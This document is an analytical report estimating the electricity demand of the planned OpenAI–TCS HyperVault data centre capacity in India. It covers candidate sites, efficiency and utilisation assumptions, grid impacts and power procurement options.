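# Electricity and water demands of the OpenAI–TCS data centre capacity in India

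## What OpenAI and TCS agreed, and where the capacity may be built

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, a new data centre business in India. HyperVault is a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company and a member of the Tata Group. Data centres house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The agreement starts with 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity and may grow to 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. The companies measure capacity in electrical power because it limits how many AI chips a site can run. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and removing it takes more electricity and, in many designs, a lot of water.

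TCS put India's total data centre capacity at about 1.5 GW in November 2025 and expected it to pass 10 GW by 2030. OpenAI's first 100 MW is equal to about 7% of the 2025 total, and the full gigawatt to about two thirds.

### HyperVault, its owners and its money

TCS set up HyperVault in 2025 to build data centres for AI companies and "hyperscalers", the few firms, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that run computing on a very large scale. That November it brought in the investment firm TPG as a partner. TCS said the two would invest up to Rs 18,000 crore (180 billion rupees) over a few years and that HyperVault would also borrow. TPG will invest up to Rs 8,820 crore for a final stake of between 27.5% and 49%, so TCS keeps the majority. Some of TPG's money comes through its climate investing arm, TPG Rise Climate, whose backers may ask how green the power is.

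The partners' equity of Rs 18,000 crore would cover only part of the cost of 1 GW. On a call with investors on 31 October 2025, Deepesh Kiran Nanda, who now runs HyperVault, put the capital cost at close to Rs 45 crore per MW before interest (TCS, 2025). At that rate, 1 GW would cost about Rs 45,000 crore, and the equity would cover 40% of it. By September 2026 TCS was quoting up to Rs 70,000 crore to "build and manage" a campus of up to 1 GW in Hyderabad, and the equity is about a quarter of that. The two figures may not cover the same things. The rest has to come from lenders or other partners, and lenders to this sort of project generally want to see a tenant first.

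Samir Seksaria, the chief financial officer of TCS, said on the October call that HyperVault would add capacity in phases of 100 to 200 MW and reach its peak in five to seven years. OpenAI's 100 MW is therefore one phase of the smallest size, and a gigawatt would take five to ten phases.

### "Potential" and "option"

OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 18 February at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, as part of Stargate, its global data centre programme. It said capacity would start at 100 MW "with potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time". On 19 February, Tata Group (2026) described a multi-year partnership with an initial phase of 100 MW and "an option to scale to 1 GW".

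In commercial use, an option gives one party the right to call for more, usually on terms agreed in advance, and obliges the other to deliver it. The word "potential" creates no obligation. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell who holds the option, when it lapses or what it costs to use.

The one-word difference may mean little, because the two announcements also disagree elsewhere and were evidently not matched line by line. OpenAI said the business version of ChatGPT would go first to hundreds of thousands of TCS employees, while Tata Group wrote of several thousand employees across the group. TCS has, however, repeated its wording to investors. In its *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), held on 9 April, the chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, again spoke of 100 MW with an option on 1 GW. On either wording, only the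 first 100 MW resembles a commitment. The other 900 MW may be built, but treating the electricity or water needs of the full gigawatt as settled goes further than either company has.

### What the megawatts measure

Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which equipment uses electricity. The amount used is that rate multiplied by time, so equipment that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

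A data centre's "100 MW" can refer to either its IT load or its site load. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws, while the site load is the power that the whole data centre draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's energy use divided by the IT energy use over the same period, usually a year. If the computers use 100 MWh in a day and the whole site uses 130 MWh, the PUE for that day is 1.3. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0, which would mean that the site used no energy for cooling and lost none in the wiring.

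A similar ratio for water, water usage effectiveness (WUE), is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy. If the same computers use 100 MWh (100,000 kilowatt-hours) in a day and the cooling equipment uses 50,000 litres, the WUE is 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Neither ratio measures total use, so a site that runs twice as many computers can double its electricity and water use without changing either ratio. WUE in this form also leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

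OpenAI and TCS have not said whether the 100 MW is the IT load or the load of the whole site. If it is the IT load, the site would draw 130 MW with the computers at full load, assuming a PUE of 1.3, the top of HyperVault's stated target range. If it is the site load, the computers would get only about 77 MW. At 1 GW, the two readings would differ by 300 MW of grid demand, three times the capacity of the first phase. The IT load is the more likely meaning, because data centre landlords usually sell capacity by the power available to the tenant's computers.

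### Who controls what in a passive data centre

Seksaria told investors in October 2025 that HyperVault's business plan covered "only passive data centers". In a passive data centre, the owner supplies the land, building, power and cooling, and the customer brings the computers. Seksaria did not rule out owning the computers too, but said this would depend on special terms with a main customer. Neither company has said publicly which arrangement OpenAI signed, but the passive one is the default, and nothing announced since suggests otherwise.

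If this holds, HyperVault and OpenAI will each control part of the site's electricity use. HyperVault designs the cooling, so it largely determines the PUE and decides whether the site evaporates water. OpenAI chooses the chips and how hard to run them. A hall with room for 100 MW of computers might average 90 MW if OpenAI trains models there around the clock, and a good deal less if it answers questions from Indian users, because most of them sleep at the same time. OpenAI's announcement suggests the second use, since it mentions faster responses and keeping Indian data in India. TCS has declined to predict the mix. Its chief strategy officer, Mangesh Sathe, said on the October call that each customer would decide the balance between training models and running them, and that HyperVault would build for both.

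TCS can make a believable promise about efficiency but not about total consumption, which depends on OpenAI. OpenAI has published no figure for it.

Nanda also outlined a pricing model in which HyperVault would charge rent plus a margin on the electricity it supplies. HyperVault would then arrange the power and presumably earn more when OpenAI uses more. It has good reason to look for cheap electricity, but much less reason to want OpenAI to limit its use.

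### The promises and the gaps

In the February announcement, Tata Group described HyperVault as having green energy, liquid cooling and high rack density. A rack is a cabinet of computers, and its density is the power it draws. Nanda said on a call in October 2025 that HyperVault was planning for 50 kilowatts (kW) to about 370 kW per rack, with an average of 240 kW. Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak, the analyst hosting the call, put racks for less demanding work at 10 to 12 kW. 100 MW of computers would fill roughly 420 racks at 240 kW each, but more than 8,000 at 12 kW. Removing 240 kW of heat from a single rack with moving air is difficult, so HyperVault plans to cool most of the load with liquid.

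Liquid cooling and dense racks are thus close to being one promise, and a fairly safe one, because the newest AI chips more or less require both. The chips don't require green power, and the wording of that promise has changed. In November 2025 TCS listed "energy efficiency" among HyperVault's features. By February 2026 HyperVault was to be "powered by green energy". In September TCS wrote that the Hyderabad campus would "leverage" green energy along with "water-neutral design principles", which would allow it to buy rather little green energy. These statements all describe HyperVault or one of its campuses in general, and none is publicly known to be a term of the deal with OpenAI.

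The February announcements did not name a site, give an opening date, or say who would generate the electricity or where the water would come from. Outsiders would need these details to check the plans.

In its story on the announcement, syndicated by NDTV as *OpenAI, Tata To Build Data Centre Infrastructure In India*, AFP reported that data centres need huge amounts of electricity and of water for cooling, which has caused alarm at a time when countries have promised to decarbonise their grids. AFP was describing data centres in general and gave no estimate for this project. The worry is fair, but how far it applies here depends a good deal on the site, since Indian states differ in their water supplies, weather and rules for buying power.

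### The search for a site

TCS was looking at land before it had a customer. In October 2025 Nanda named Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bangalore, New Delhi and Pune as examples of possible locations. Press reports described talks on 500 MW of capacity in December 2025 and on a 120 MW centre in Navi Mumbai in January 2026. Both figures come only from press reports, and neither appeared in the February announcements. On the April results call, TCS chief executive K Krithivasan listed "land parcel finalizations" among HyperVault's achievements for the quarter but did not say where the parcels were.

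Reports in July identified two possible sites. According to w.media's *TCS adds Anakapalli and Pune sites to fuel its data center push* (2026), TCS had reportedly secured 200 acres in Anakapalli district from the government of Andhra Pradesh. The land is near the port city of Visakhapatnam, where Google is already building a 1 GW data centre. The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, named the TCS land as the site of OpenAI's first data centre in India. As of 21 July, neither OpenAI nor TCS had confirmed what the land was for.

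The other parcel is 88 acres at Bopkhel, a suburb in the north of Pune. HyperVault confirmed this purchase in a disclosure to the stock exchange, saying it paid Rs 640.50 crore to Hemisphere Properties, a state-owned company. Oladimeji (2026), in *Tata Acquires Land in India for Planned OpenAI Data Centers*, noted that the reports did not confirm OpenAI as the user of either site, although the headline suggests it.

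Then on 5 September TCS announced that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 GW. The News Minute's *‘This decade is one of AI’* places it in Bharat Future City, a new city that the state government is planning. TCS itself has confirmed the land and the intended size, but it is less clear how binding the arrangement with the state is. The headline of Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026) calls it a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions more than obligations.

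TCS did not link the gigawatt in Hyderabad to the gigawatt in OpenAI's option. In its announcement, it did not mention OpenAI, referring only to "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers", and said it would build in step with customer demand. TCS has other potential customers for the space. In April it said that its talks with several such companies had moved on to design and site checks, and that each wanted 100 to 200 MW.

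Acreage gives a rough estimate of how much capacity each site could hold. Hyderabad works out at about 3.8 MW per acre, and the table applies that density to the other two parcels. It also estimates completion dates by adding 18 months, TCS's stated construction time, to the month each parcel was reported.

| Site | Land | Capacity at Hyderabad's density | Tie to OpenAI | 18 months after the land news |
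|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anakapalli | 200 acres, reported | about 760 MW | Named in the press, unconfirmed | January 2028 |
| Bopkhel, Pune | 88 acres, confirmed | about 330 MW | None confirmed | January 2028 |
| Hyderabad | 264 acres, confirmed | up to 1,000 MW (TCS's figure) | None stated | March 2028 |

Each of the three parcels has room for the first 100 MW. On these numbers, only Hyderabad could take the whole gigawatt, though Anakapalli could be built more densely, and the February wording doesn't require a single site. Together the parcels would hold about 2 GW, roughly twice the most OpenAI might take up, so some of the land is very likely for other customers. Anakapalli remains the best guess for the first phase, but that guess rests on one newspaper's report and was made before the Hyderabad land was public.

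### Whether building has begun

Nanda told investors in October 2025 that construction would take 18 months from the point when land was available and HyperVault decided to start. He also said HyperVault would build only against firm demand. With land in hand and OpenAI signed up as a customer, HyperVault may have met both conditions for starting by the summer of 2026.

TCS has not announced the start of construction. TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), from its July results call, mentions HyperVault once, where Krithivasan credits its partnerships with helping to win two large IT services contracts. Nobody on the call mentioned OpenAI's site or any construction. The September announcement on Hyderabad gave no starting date either. IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026), on the October results, does not mention HyperVault, though a short news agency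 story about profits would not necessarily cover it.

The silence has at least two possible explanations. Customers often insist on keeping their sites secret, so work may be further along than TCS has disclosed. Alternatively, the demand may not yet be firm in Nanda's sense. Saluja said on the October call that hyperscalers in India tend to pick a location early but sign a binding contract only once all the approvals are in place. When asked whether HyperVault already had such contracts, Nanda cited only "active interest" and inquiries. The February agreement went further, but how much further is not public.

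Construction dates will help to decide between them. Seksaria expected HyperVault's first revenue around the "FY27-28 mark", which means by the end of March 2028, when that Indian financial year ends. HyperVault's construction time is 18 months, so work on the first phase had to begin by the end of September 2026 to meet that date. *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) gives a later target of 2 June 2028 for the Hyderabad campus, the only opening date in circulation for any of the sites. TCS has not confirmed it, and 2 June is the anniversary of Telangana's founding as a state, so the date may have been chosen more for political reasons than for engineering ones. A named site with a contractor at work on it would be better evidence of where OpenAI's capacity will be built. If HyperVault does not break ground until April 2027, the first 100 MW would be ready in October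 2028.

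## Estimating the electricity demand

No consumption figure has been published, so this section estimates one. The site makes little difference to the estimate because most of the electricity goes to the computers, which use about the same amount in Pune as in Hyderabad. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Decide whether "100 MW" means the IT load or the site load. If it means the site load, divide it by the PUE to get the IT load.
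2. Choose a utilisation, which is the average IT load over a year as a share of the maximum the site can support.
3. Multiply by the PUE, to add cooling and electrical losses.
4. Multiply by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

As a formula:

Annual energy = IT load × utilisation × PUE × 8,760

When the IT load is in megawatts, the result is in megawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for national electricity totals, is one million megawatt-hours.

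The reference case used in the rest of this report assumes 100 MW of IT load, 80% utilisation and a PUE of 1.3. On average, the computers draw 80 MW and the whole site draws 104 MW, so the site uses 0.91 TWh a year. The table compares this with a lower and a higher case, both with the same PUE.

| Case | IT load | Utilisation | Average site draw | Annual energy, 100 MW | Annual energy, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
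| "100 MW" is the site load | 77 MW | 80% | 80 MW | 0.70 TWh | 7.0 TWh |
| Reference case | 100 MW | 80% | 104 MW | 0.91 TWh | 9.1 TWh |
| Computers always at full load | 100 MW | 100% | 130 MW | 1.14 TWh | 11.4 TWh |

The highest result is more than 60% above the lowest, though all three start from the same advertised figure. The last column multiplies by ten, which assumes that later phases will resemble the first.

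### The efficiency target

On TCS's October 2025 investor call, Nanda said HyperVault's PUE would be between 1.25 and 1.3, compared with 1.45 to 1.6 for air-cooled data centres in India. With the other reference assumptions unchanged, 100 MW of capacity would use 0.88 to 0.91 TWh a year at HyperVault's target PUE and 1.02 to 1.12 TWh at the air-cooled PUE.

Liquid cooling lowers the PUE because air carries very little heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans have to push huge volumes of air past the computers, and chillers usually have to cool it first. Water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so pumps can remove the same heat with much less power. In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, liquid in a closed loop passes through plates fixed to the processors. This close contact transfers heat so well that even fairly warm liquid can cool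 the chips, so the chillers run less.

Dense racks lower the PUE only indirectly, because they practically require liquid cooling. HyperVault's planned average of 240 kW per rack is high even for AI. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, put AI racks at 30 to 100 kW.

HyperVault would still cool about 30% of the load with air. If that part had the PUE of 1.45 to 1.6 that Nanda quoted, the liquid-cooled part would need a PUE of about 1.17 for the whole site to average between 1.25 and 1.3. The target is therefore consistent with his other figures, though 1.17 leaves little room for electrical losses and pumping in a hot climate.

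It is also a design target for a data centre that does not yet exist. Nanda said that the PUE would depend on the design if a customer brought its own, so OpenAI's specification could raise or lower it. PUE also tends to rise when computers sit idle, because some of the cooling and electrical equipment draws power regardless. If half of a 30 MW overhead never varied, a site with a PUE of 1.3 at full load would have a PUE of 1.45 when running its computers at 50%.

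### How hard the computers will run

The 80% utilisation figure is the least well-supported number in the estimate. It is a judgement, and HyperVault has no operating AI site to check it against. Huang and colleagues describe training as a consistently high load with sharp dips when the computers pause to save their progress. They describe inference, or answering users' queries, as often having a low average load with bursts. Their charts of these patterns are simulations, so they are better evidence that training has a higher average load than of how large the difference is.

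Existing Indian data centres offer a rough check. Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026) quotes Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, who put data centres' current share at around 0.5%. India's total electricity supply in the year to March 2026 was 1,707 TWh, according to the *Load Generation Balance Report 2026-27* by the Central Electricity Authority, the government's planning and statistics body for electricity. Half a per cent of that is 8.5 TWh, an average draw of just under 1 GW.

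The Indian data centres drawing that power have a total capacity of about 1,575 MW according to the government figure reported in Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres*, or about 1.9 GW according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). They run at about 60% of capacity if the lower figure measures site load, or at about a third if the higher figure measures IT load and the average PUE is 1.5.

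Both figures are well below 80%. But the national total includes new halls that customers have not yet filled, and ordinary business servers that idle at night. A single tenant with a building full of expensive AI chips has much more reason to keep them busy. Even so, 80% looks more likely to be too high than too low if OpenAI uses the site mainly to serve Indian users.

The reference case responds to each assumption as follows:

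| Change to the reference case | Annual energy, 100 MW | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 60% | 0.68 TWh | −25% |
| Utilisation of 100% | 1.14 TWh | +25% |
| "100 MW" is the site load | 0.70 TWh | −23% |
| PUE of 1.25 | 0.88 TWh | −4% |
| PUE of 1.6 | 1.12 TWh | +23% |

Utilisation affects the estimate most. The PUE, the only one of these numbers that HyperVault has published, has little effect within the promised range, but it would have a large effect if the liquid cooling underperformed and the site were only as efficient as an older air-cooled one.

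Some of this uncertainty will go away before the site opens. An application for a grid connection of around 130 MW would suggest that "100 MW" is the IT load, although developers often ask for some margin. Once the site is open, a year of meter readings would test the remaining assumptions. If a site with 100 MW of IT load used more than 1.14 TWh in a year, its PUE would have to be above 1.3, because the computers cannot run at more than 100% of that load. A reading far below 0.7 TWh would suggest that some computers were idle or not installed, which would be normal in the first year but more significant in the third.

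### Against the demand of India and three states

In the reference case, the first 100 MW would use about 0.05% of India's 2025–26 electricity supply. The full gigawatt would use 0.53%, slightly more than all of the country's data centres seem to use now. India's electricity requirement grew by only 13.5 TWh in 2025–26, and the full gigawatt would use about two thirds of that amount. The Central Electricity Authority attributes the low demand to unforeseen summer weather, so the gigawatt would equal a smaller share of the growth in a more typical year.

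However, the load would fall on one or two states, where it would make up a larger share of demand. The table uses peak demand from the Central Electricity Authority (2026) and the authority's forecasts of annual requirement. Peak demand is the highest load at any moment, so the comparison assumes the site runs at full load, which is 130 MW for the first phase and 1,300 MW for one gigawatt of capacity.

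| Area (candidate site) | Peak demand, April–July 2026 | First phase, share of peak | Full gigawatt, share of peak | Full gigawatt, share of 2026–27 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana (Hyderabad) | 17,005 MW | 0.8% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Andhra Pradesh (Anakapalli) | 15,019 MW | 0.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Maharashtra (Pune) | 32,430 MW | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| India | 270,832 MW | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

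The figures for a full gigawatt in Maharashtra are mostly theoretical, since the Pune parcel is probably too small for that much capacity. In Telangana or Andhra Pradesh, a gigawatt would be a serious addition, because a single customer would add demand equal to roughly a twelfth of the state's peak demand.

The authority forecasts that all three states will fall short of peak demand in 2026–27, by 3,420 MW in Telangana, 2,231 MW in Andhra Pradesh and 2,137 MW in Maharashtra. A full gigawatt in Hyderabad would widen Telangana's gap by more than a third. However, the forecasts count only the supply each state has arranged in advance, and a state that runs short can buy from others over the national grid. Between April and July 2026, unmet peak demand was 3 MW in Telangana, 5 MW in Andhra Pradesh and 113 MW in Maharashtra. The forecasts can also be too high. For 2025–26, the authority expected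 a national peak of 269 GW, but the actual peak was 245 GW.

Local power lines may be a bigger problem than statewide electricity totals. In ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026), Jitesh Patil, who heads one of Telangana's distribution companies, says that data centre demand can jump by half a gigawatt and that, without stronger lines, the resulting voltage swings could trip the grid. In The India Forum's *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (2026), the unnamed head of a Bangalore data centre firm says India can easily host many 100 MW sites, but that 1 GW at one site would mean revamping the grid. Expanding a site from 100 MW to 1 GW would therefore multiply its energy demand by ten, but would probably multiply the engineering work by more than that.

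### Official projections

The government's projections of data centre demand have risen almost fivefold in a year and a half. The Ministry of Power's *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025), a reply to Parliament that February, put demand at 5,640 MW by the financial year 2031–32. An annexe lists the 22 projects that make up this total. The largest is 1,500 MW at Shadnagar in Telangana, and the only one in Andhra Pradesh is 200 MW at Visakhapatnam. The list is now out of date, as Google's three planned centres around Visakhapatnam alone come to 2.5 GW, according to The India Forum.

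By March 2026 the estimate had reached 13.56 GW, according to PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*. On 27 July the Ministry of Power gave Parliament its highest estimate so far, an additional 26.3 GW from AI data centres by 2031–32. S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026) reports that the ministry expects to meet this demand mainly with renewable energy.

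The July figure is an addition to existing demand, while the March figure was a total, so the usual description of the July figure as "nearly double" the March one compares slightly different quantities. More importantly, BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032* explains that the 26.3 GW comes from proposals that developers have submitted to state authorities. Submitting a proposal costs little, and a developer can approach several states with the same project. An executive at a Delhi AI firm told The India Forum that companies might announce 100 MW but were building 10 MW, and would add more only once that was full.

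The government has not settled on the 26.3 GW projected in July. IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026) reports that an official September factsheet projects capacity of nearly 8 GW by 2030 and demand of 17 GW by 2031–32. The 8 GW figure is fairly plausible, since Energetica India's *India's Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026) counts 1.7 GW in operation, 1.3 GW under construction and 3.2 GW with land, power and permits secured, a total of 6.2 GW. To go from 6.2 GW to the July projection, India would have to build about 20 GW in roughly two years after 2030. The 26.3 GW figure is better read as a measure of developers' ambitions and a ceiling for planners than as a forecast.

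Officials have nonetheless treated this demand as manageable. Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026), whose headline omits the dash in "24–26", reports that Ghanshyam Prasad, chair of the Central Electricity Authority, said even 24 to 26 GW would not be much of overall demand and that planners had already allowed for it. The ministry expects national demand to peak at just over 380 GW in 2031–32. 26.3 GW would be about 7% of that, which is not a small share for one industry.

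Karandikar had said the day before that data centres might use up to 2% of India's electricity within a decade. Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand* gives a projected national requirement of 3,365 TWh by 2035–36, 2% of which is 67 TWh. A load of 26.3 GW at 80% utilisation would use 184 TWh, or 5.5%. Both officials could be right only if the data centres ran at less than 30% of capacity, which would be too low to justify building them. Karandikar's 2% fits a build-out of around 10 GW much better.

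### Two per cent or six

Officials and companies tend to compare data centre demand with India's installed generating capacity, which was 520.5 GW in January 2026. A 10 GW load is about 2% of that. In The News Minute's *Are India's net zero targets and AI ambitions on a collision course?*, Maitri Singh of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit, calls this comparison misleading and says 10 GW is roughly 6% of India's dependable round-the-clock supply. Singh attributes the 6% figure to unnamed experts and does not show how it was calculated.

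The objection to the 2% figure is sound, because installed capacity counts every solar panel at its midday peak output and a data centre also runs at night.

The 6% figure implies a dependable supply of about 167 GW. According to Singh's column, coal and lignite plants run at about 70% of their capacity on average (their plant load factor). India has 249 GW of thermal plants, which burn coal, lignite or gas, and 70% of that is 174 GW. Ten gigawatts is 5.7% of 174 GW, close enough to 6% to suggest that the estimate was calculated this way. More recent data raise the share to 6.7%. Thermal plants generated 1,307 TWh in 2025–26, an average of 149 GW, according to the Central Electricity Authority's *Energy Generation, Programme, and Plant Load Factor* (2026).

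However, the plant load factor measures how much the plants ran, not how much they could have run. It fell from 70% to 65% in 2025–26, when demand hardly grew. By this measure, India's dependable supply shrank that year, but the measure can fall without any power station closing. In March 2026, thermal plants averaged 161 GW. The measure also excludes nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which averaged another 25 GW over the year.

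A better test is to compare demand with what the grid can supply at night. At 22:28 on 14 July 2026, the grid met a demand of 253 GW without solar power, according to Power Foundation of India's *Monthly Snapshot India Power Sector* (2026). Ten gigawatts is 4% of that. The share could be higher on a still spring night, when the grid may have less hydro and wind power than during the monsoon.

| Yardstick | Size | A 10 GW load | OpenAI's full gigawatt (1.3 GW at the site) |
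|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, January 2026 | 520.5 GW | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Highest demand met after dark, July 2026 | 253 GW | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Average supply from all sources, 2025–26 | 195 GW | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Average thermal output, 2025–26 | 149 GW | 6.7% | 0.9% |

The fairest figure for 10 GW is about 4 to 5%. Singh's 6% is closer to this than the official 2%, although "dependable" is the wrong word for what the 6% measures. The choice of national figure hardly matters for OpenAI's own load, because the full gigawatt is below 1% in every row of the table. The choice matters much more for the ministry's 26.3 GW, which is 5% of the capacity installed in January 2026 but 10% of what the grid delivered on that July night.

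## Supplying the power around the clock

In the reference case, the first phase draws an average of 104 MW at the site, day and night, in every season. Solar plants stop generating at dusk, and Indian wind farms generate much of their annual output during the monsoon. HyperVault has to keep the computers running without a break and also find clean electricity for the hours when solar and wind supply little. It could keep the computers running and still not find enough clean electricity for those hours.

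### From the power plant to the rack

The electricity will come from generators that may be hundreds of kilometres away. High-voltage lines will carry it to substations near the site, where transformers will lower the voltage. Feeder lines will then carry it to the site's switchgear, the switches and breakers that isolate faults and switch between supplies. More transformers and a set of batteries will sit between the switchgear and the server racks.

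The grid pools the output of every generator connected to it, so a contract with a wind farm does not direct that farm's electricity to the data centre. The contract determines only who pays whom. Whether a data centre runs on green power therefore depends partly on accounting, including the period over which its consumption is compared with the green power it has contracted.

On TCS's October 2025 investor call, Nanda said HyperVault was looking at connections from two substations. If one fails, the other has to supply the whole site, so each connection needs capacity for the full 130 MW. The substations also need to be fed by separate lines, or a single fault upstream could cut off both. Nanda described the design as "Tier 3 plus". In the Uptime Institute's grading of data centres, Tier III means that staff can take any one piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without switching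 off the computers.

If both connections fail, batteries known as an uninterruptible power supply immediately carry the load until backup generators start. Supplying 130 MW for five minutes takes only about 11 MWh of battery capacity. The generators then have to run until the outage ends. Twelve hours at full load would use 1,560 MWh, and generating that would burn around 400,000 litres of diesel at a typical quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour (kWh). HyperVault has not said what generators it will install. Rajshekhar's *How Should India Power Its Data Centres?* (2026), an investigation for the climate news site CarbonCopy, quotes Anshuman Magazine of the property firm CBRE, who lists diesel backup as part of the usual arrangement at sites of up to about 100 MW.

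This equipment does little to make the supply greener, because its batteries last only five minutes. Supplying 104 MW through 13 hours of darkness and weak sun would take about 1,350 MWh, more than a hundred times what the batteries can deliver.

### What HyperVault told investors

Besides the two substations, Nanda listed captive power and large-scale batteries. He did not say in which sense he meant "captive". In Indian electricity law, it describes a plant in which the user holds a qualifying ownership stake, and the plant can be far away. In the data centre business, it often just means generators on the premises.

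Nanda, who once held senior posts at Tata Power, the group's electricity company, said HyperVault would offer a power mix "high on green energy". He said green power was cheaper than current grid prices "even on a round-the-clock basis", so HyperVault could add a margin and still be competitive.

Saluja doubted this for two reasons. Large customers in India usually pay for power at cost, which would leave no margin, and buyers of renewable power often have to pay the local distributor to carry it. Nanda replied that it was "early days" on the first point and that the comparison already included delivery to the site's switchgear.

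In that second answer, Nanda described the supply as a mix of renewable and grid power but gave no figure for the grid's share. Grid power was part of the plan from the beginning. TCS also left the mix open in September 2026, when it described HyperVault's "energy model that brings together green power and reliability".

Nanda also argued that India has an advantage over Western countries, where developers without adequate grid connections build their own power plants on site. He said Indian grids have become reliable enough to make this unnecessary. This claim is reasonable for a 100 MW site but harder to defend for a 1 GW site.

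### Four ways to buy the power

In the reference case, each additional rupee per kWh adds Rs 91 crore to the annual electricity bill. The prices below are approximate and based on 2025 auctions and typical charges. None is an offer to HyperVault.

The simplest route is to buy from the **local distribution company**, which supplies whatever mix of power it has. The site pays for the energy, the capacity it reserves, and any fuel surcharge or electricity duty. Large industrial users pay roughly Rs 6 to 9 per kWh in all, depending on the state. Data centres may pay less. Rajshekhar reports that Telangana promises them electricity "at the cost of generation" and that Andhra Pradesh has given Google and Reliance a discount of Rs 1 per kWh for 15 years. If a nearby substation has spare capacity, a connection might take a year or two. The main drawback is that the power is no greener than the distributor's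 mix, which at night is mostly coal.

Under national open-access rules from 2022, any user with a load of 100 kW or more can buy renewable power over the grid from a generator of its choice. Solar power without storage sold for about Rs 2.5 per kWh in 2025 auctions. The buyer also pays for transmission, local delivery and losses. It usually pays a cross-subsidy surcharge, which helps the distributor keep farm and household tariffs low, and sometimes an additional surcharge for power the distributor has contracted but can no longer sell to that customer. Together these charges often add Rs 1 to 3 per kWh.

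One of the charges, for interstate transmission, is rising for new solar and wind plants. India waived it for plants finished by June 2025. Those finished in the following year pay 25% of the charge, and the share rises by 25 percentage points each year until plants finished after June 2028 pay in full. A solar farm built to open alongside HyperVault's first phase in early 2028 would pay 75%.

A solar farm takes one to two years to build, and a wind farm usually takes longer, but transmission lines can take longer than either. In Tata Power's *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Praveer Sinha said the company had 500 MW of renewable capacity ready on 30 June that could not start because the transmission system was late. Grid operators also tell plants to produce less, usually because the lines are full. The chief financial officer, Sanjeev Churiwala, put this lost output,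 called curtailment, at about 5% across the industry.

Under Indian rules, the users of a captive plant must own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output each year. In return, they avoid the cross-subsidy and additional surcharges, which could lower the price of solar power at the site to Rs 3 to 4 per kWh. Several users can share a plant, an arrangement called group captive. Tata Power has set up a 198 MW wind project of this kind at Karur in Tamil Nadu.

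The ownership stake need not cost much. Enough solar to match the first phase's annual use might cost around Rs 1,700 crore. If lenders financed 70% of that, a 26% share of the rest would be about Rs 130 crore, compared with about Rs 4,500 crore for the first phase of the data centre. A plant wholly owned by Tata Power would not obviously qualify just because both companies belong to the Tata Group.

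The consumption rule is a bigger risk for a new data centre. If OpenAI installs its computers slowly and the site averages less than 53 MW in a year, it would use less than 51% of the output of a plant sized for 104 MW. The plant would then lose its captive status for that year, and the surcharges would apply to all the power.

Under a round-the-clock contract, one seller combines solar, wind and storage and promises to supply power steadily or in an agreed pattern. Indian tenders call some of these contracts "firm and dispatchable renewable energy". Tata Power has signed such contracts for 80 MW with its own distribution business in Mumbai, and in August 2026 it announced the commissioning of a 190.5 MW project of this type in Rajasthan (Tata Power, 2026). Auction prices were about Rs 5 per kWh in 2025, and a private buyer would also pay open access charges. Sellers typically get about two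 years to build.

"Round-the-clock" power contracts rarely cover every hour. Many require the seller to deliver 80 to 90% of the agreed energy over a month or a year, and the buyer gets the rest elsewhere. HyperVault would also compete for this power with state distributors, which Sinha said now want firm or round-the-clock power rather than plain solar.

| Route | Rough cost at the site, per kWh | Time to build | What can go wrong |
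|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution company | Rs 6–9 | 1–2 years, if a substation has room | Tariffs rise; supply is mostly coal at night |
| Open access, solar | Rs 3.5–5.5, daytime only | 1–2 years, plus any new lines | States raise charges; lines are late; curtailment |
| Captive solar | Rs 3–4, daytime only | 1–2 years, plus any new lines | The site uses too little and loses the exemption |
| Round-the-clock contract | Rs 6–8 | About 2 years or more | The seller is late or delivers less than it promised |

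Nanda's claim about cost is therefore plausible, but it may not hold in every state. Round-the-clock renewable power should cost less than grid power where industrial tariffs are high, as in Maharashtra, but may not where tariffs are lower or data centres get a special discount.

A cheaper mix would be 46% daytime solar at Rs 4.5 and 54% distributor power at Rs 7.5. The average price would be Rs 6.1, which would save about Rs 125 crore a year compared with buying everything from the distributor. HyperVault could truthfully tell investors that its green mix cost less than grid power, even though more than half the electricity would still come from the grid. Because HyperVault plans to earn a margin on power, it has the most reason to choose this mix unless OpenAI's contract requires something stricter.

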